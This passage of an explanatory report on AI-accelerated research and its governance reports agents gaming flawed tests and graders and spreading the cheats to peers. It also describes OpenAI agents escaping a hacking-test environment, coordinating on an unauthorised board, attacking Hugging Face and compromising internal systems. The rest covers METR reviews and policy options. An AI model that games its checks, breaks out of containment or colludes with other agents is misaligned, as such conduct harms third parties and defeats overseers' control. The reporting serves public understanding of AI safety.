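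Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated too, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, cheating had risen from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they posted warnings.

The habit of cheating didn't always last. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting new tasks with fresh copies may therefore be an easy and effective precaution.

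All the OpenAI models Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This shows that cheating doesn't inevitably spread when agents work together. It doesn't settle which company's models are safer, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid's experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the first cheat was planted. Real projects may contain fewer temptations, but they also have more ways to cheat. tbreak, a technology site, reports a similar result from a study of 100 agents that were proving mathematical statements. The agents had honestly solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and they used it to get the remaining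 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

Companies can't keep agents apart without losing some of the productivity that large teams gain from sharing. Wen and colleagues got their best results when they copied every finding directly into each agent's workspace. The same copying would spread bad habits as fast as good ideas.

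### The incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public first heard that one or two agents were involved, but about 700 took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, looking for a way to get past the hacking test. Agents later also compromised some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

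The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test, so this was reward hacking on a much larger and more harmful scale than in Vaid's experiments. So many agents are also hard to keep track of, because at one minute per message or file, one person would need more than 140 working days to read everything on the board.

It is less clear how much the agents corrupted each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway, then given them better methods and an excuse. The foundation has seen no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the attack.

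OpenAI responded with what it called "strict controls" on its testing systems, and accepted that some would slow its research. According to TechCentral.ie, the company also disclosed the software flaw the agents had used and invited Hugging Face to join its private programme for evaluating models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing across the industry.

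OpenAI also let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research (2026), investigate. They sent three people, who spent a total of six days at the company. Their 91-page analysis deals mainly with one week in July and leaves out the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, for which the only public account is the company's.

### What METR's reviews found

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In 2026 it asked METR to review several of these reports. METR became more critical as it moved from assessing how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence to assessing whether that evidence was strong enough.

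METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, was much less favourable. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field.

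METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the danger that models pursue aims their developers never intended. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

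It is worrying if a company's models are safe because they are weak. Each improvement makes them less safe, and cheap AI labour speeds up those improvements. Better training and monitoring would have to be in place before the models are strong enough to be dangerous.

The October review was fairly brief and could draw only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The company was less open about its research speed, and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about Anthropic. Still, its wish not to help competitors is reasonable, and the secrecy may even be good for safety if it slows a race between companies.

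### Less time to respond

Faster research leaves less time to deal with each new model. If a government takes two years to pass a law and AI companies produce a new generation of models every six months, four generations will appear before the law passes. If research becomes twice as fast, eight generations will appear in that time, and the law may address problems that no longer matter.

Reviewers also struggle to keep up with new models. When METR published its verdict on Opus 4.6 in May, Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model, Mythos Preview, since at least March. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks. AI agents could shorten the analysis, but probably not the interviews with staff or the negotiations over what to publish. Anthropic wrote that AI able to build its own successor could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

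Cheap labour also helps defenders find and fix security flaws before attackers, human or AI, can use them. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits people using Claude with finding more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 such flaws that major organisations disclosed in July, roughly five times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview.

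After agents find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. If agents found 2,500 flaws a month and maintainers could fix 1,500, the backlog would grow by 12,000 a year. Agents can write many of the fixes, but a hospital that has to shut down a system to update it can't do so every day.

Defenders may also have worse access to AI than attackers. OpenAI's agents didn't need anyone's permission to operate, but Hugging Face said it couldn't use commercial American models to analyse the July attack, because it would have had to give them large volumes of real attack commands. Safeguards that stop criminals from using a model can easily block victims who are investigating an attack.

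Cheap labour is therefore most useful for defence in software, where agents can do most of the work from start to finish. It helps much less with defences that depend on laws, inspections or public debate. Supervising AI research requires both software defences and these slower ones, which are already behind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given how uncertain researchers still are about whether models share their developers' aims.

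Companies could use cheap research labour to do more safety research on each model instead of improving their models faster. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research compute on safety and 94% on improving its models, and agents then double the output of both kinds of research. The company could keep improving its models at the old pace with 47% of its compute and spend the other 53% on safety. Each new model would then get almost 18 times as much safety research as before. But a rival that put all its gains into capability would improve its models twice as fast, so few companies are likely to make this choice alone.

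## What could governments and companies do about it?

Few companies will slow down alone, so most people who want slower AI development want governments to set rules for everyone. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" the field, or control how fast it moves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections: rules might protect the biggest companies from competition, China might not go along, and the companies could in theory stop by themselves.

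In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities must improve more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

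### What companies have to disclose

Governments can't set a sensible pace if they don't know how fast research is going. OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A new OpenAI employee hoped AI safety organisations would publish figures too, so outsiders could see whether capability or safety research was speeding up more.

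The main weakness of voluntary figures is that each company chooses what to count, so even honest figures are hard to compare. Publishing them might also encourage a race, since a company has good reason to hurry if it learns that a rival's research has doubled in speed.

Current law barely regulates models that companies use only internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest. Large developers must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe from their internal use of models. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months, but the summaries aren't public. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

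New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's usual 15 days. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before then. A voluntary code calls for companies to assess risks earlier, but it is unclear how far these rules cover a model that a company never intends to sell. None of the three laws requires companies to publish how much of their research is done by AI.

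Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. That may not be often enough. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to about 26% in six months, so the whole increase could have happened between two reports.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can check what a company says about itself. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

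Anthropic likened its assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners work only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can write about a problem it finds, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, though that would look bad.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law to fix this. Every frontier company would have to admit assessors, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test its models. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

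Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). But he expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. METR, for example, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but found the company's evidence inadequate. An official with the same evidence would have had to decide whether to block the models anyway.

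### Delays and waiting periods

Anthropic has also started to slow down voluntarily. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

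In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of waiting. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A company can lose much of its lead when a product is six weeks late, but the effect on dangerous capabilities can still be small because Anthropic's researchers and agents keep working in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered since November.

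Anthropic's other measure applies directly to the feedback loop. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 4.7 days. Over six such generations of models, the delay would add up to four weeks.

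In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A fixed wait has little effect while new models take six months to develop, but it would have a large one if they started to arrive every few weeks. If each generation can only be developed with the previous one's help, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year and a 14-day wait at most 26, however fast the agents work.

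| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the AI Futures Project's median estimates, and they are very uncertain. The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might be able to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

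Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

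A joint pause also needs some way to check that everyone has stopped. According to Fudan University's summary of one such proposal, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the pause would have to cover leading laboratories in several countries and be open to verification. Verification is hard to arrange when the research runs on ordinary-looking chips inside private data centres.

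### Where the chips go

OpenAI has published the best evidence of what happens when a company restricts its own research. On 20 July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and compromised some of its research systems, it shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with much tighter controls. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, of the latest models it planned to release. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety.

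On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI restricted it to more secure systems. This led to the shift described earlier, in which Astra lost 59.2% of its GPUs within a week and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. The number of GPUs working on other models rose by only 17.2%, so Astra must have been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI tracked. For every 100 GPUs in use before the restriction, Astra went from about 25 to 10 and other models went from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2%.

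OpenAI says researchers found other work for the chips they could no longer use on Astra. Restricting one model is therefore a poor way to slow a company's research as a whole. It may still be a good safety measure, since the restriction on Astra was meant to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, and experiments on weaker models are probably less risky. The figures cover one week and one kind of training, so they don't show how much the other work made up for the lost progress on Astra.

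This pattern supports the AI Futures Project's preference for capping the total compute a company can use for AI research. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving the compute for experiments would slow software progress by about 27% if research labour stayed the same. If agents did all the work and ran on the same capped chips, labour would also halve, and the pace of progress would halve too. The spare chips could serve customers or run safety research.

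A cap on the computing power used for AI research would be hard to enforce because the same GPU can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Inspectors would need detailed records of what the chips were doing. Better algorithms would also let a company do more research under the same cap, so the government would have to keep lowering it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Pachocki wrote this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and on the same day that it published figures on how heavily its researchers were using agents (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

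### Banning recursive self-improvement

Some American politicians want to ban the most dangerous research. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress.

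A ban has to define what it forbids, and *Reason* argues that the wording of the Sanders bill would make today's AI illegal. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, without anyone understanding the process. He thinks no company should do that, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between that and the current uses.

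A mandatory waiting period before research agents can use a new model would be easier to check than a rule that a person must approve each model or a limit on the share of research that AI may do. Officials would need only the date when training ended and a record of which models the agents used. A company could satisfy an approval rule with someone who approved everything. To enforce a limit on AI's share of research, officials would have to measure that share, and Anthropic's own index relies on Claude to grade Claude's work.

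Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and to leave AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. A company can't pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

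### The antitrust problem

If the government doesn't act, the companies might agree among themselves to slow down. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release worse models could affect customers in much the same way. Wanting to make AI safer may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

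The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

A company that slows down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, faces much less legal risk. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, since American courts have long protected joint lobbying. The risk is greatest when competitors agree among themselves on how long to wait or how much compute to use, which are the details that would make an agreement effective.

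The government could approve a specific agreement in advance. It did something similar in 2020, when it gave companies legal protection to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. But most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. An exemption written too broadly could let the leading companies protect their profits from smaller rivals.

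Even with permission, the companies would have to agree on a plan. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every frontier developer to accept the same one.

### Taxes on compute and AI use

Slower research would give workers more time to adapt, but it wouldn't determine who gets the income from AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats that as a separate problem and proposes ways to prepare workers and share the financial benefits.

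Governments now tax labour more heavily than the machines that might replace it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the effective US tax rate is 25.5 to 33.5% on labour and about 5% on software and equipment. A company may therefore automate a job even when a person would cost less before tax. A tax on compute, or on each token a customer buys, could narrow the gap.

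Such a tax would do little to save programmers' jobs. In the earlier example, where an agent finishes a $600 programming task for $180 on average, a 50% tax on compute would raise the cost only to $220. The tax would have to exceed 500% before the company preferred to give the task to a person, and at that rate most of the benefits of cheap AI labour would disappear.

A tax on compute could raise money. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A 10% tax on spending at that rate would raise about $4 billion a year, or $12 per American. Revenue would grow with the industry, but companies could avoid a tax on data centres by building them abroad. A tax on AI use, charged where the customer lives, would be harder to avoid.

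Governments have little experience with taxes like these. South Korea's "robot tax" of 2017 only reduced a tax break for companies that bought automated equipment. Economists who have modelled robot taxes tend to favour low or temporary ones. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) calculates an ideal rate of 1 to 3.7%. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) recommends taxing robots only until the workers who are too old to change occupation have retired.

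Those models assume that most people can still earn a living from work. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) considers what happens if they can't. Governments could at first tax what people buy instead of what they earn. If AI systems later used a growing share of resources themselves, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly.

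### Shared ownership

If most income goes to the owners of capital, governments could give people a share of the capital. Alaska has done this on a small scale since 1982. It invests part of its oil revenue and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 to $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the payments didn't reduce total employment, though more people worked part time.

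A similar fund for AI would pay very little today. If the US government owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each American would get about $12 a year. The stake would have to grow about a thousandfold to pay each person $1,000 a month. That could happen only if AI made the economy vastly larger, which is also when people would most need the money, so a fund works well as insurance.

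The government would have to acquire the shares before their value rose, and it can't be sure which companies to choose. A broad fund that owns part of every large company avoids having to choose, and would also profit if the gains went to chipmakers or to the firms that use AI. Ownership through a state fund would give people income but little control, since officials would vote the shares.

### Wage insurance and junior posts

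Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The United States tried it for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half of the lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that people who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the programme probably paid for itself. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, which covered three quarters of the loss, had much less effect on how quickly people found work.

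The American scheme would have to change to help programmers. It excluded anyone who earned more than $50,000 in the new job, so a programmer whose pay fell from $140,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing. Wage insurance also doesn't help people who never got a first job, and so far companies using AI have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff.

Subsidies for junior posts would help those beginners directly. In the earlier example, cheap agents raised a company's loss on training a junior programmer from $60,000 to $160,000 over two years. A subsidy of $50,000 a year would bring the loss back to $60,000. Subsidising 100,000 juniors at a time would cost $5 billion a year. If companies would have hired half of them anyway, each additional job would cost $100,000 a year.

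The most encouraging evidence comes from Sweden, which from 2007 roughly halved the payroll tax that employers paid for young workers. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found that this raised youth employment by two to three percentage points. Britain had less success with a levy that large employers can recover only by spending it on apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices fell by about a quarter in the levy's first full year, and many employers used the money to train existing staff.

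A subsidy makes most sense if companies will still need experienced programmers in ten years. If agents can do senior work by then, the government will have paid to train people for jobs that no longer exist. Posts that teach people to check agents' work would be a safer investment, because companies already have more checking to do than their staff can handle.
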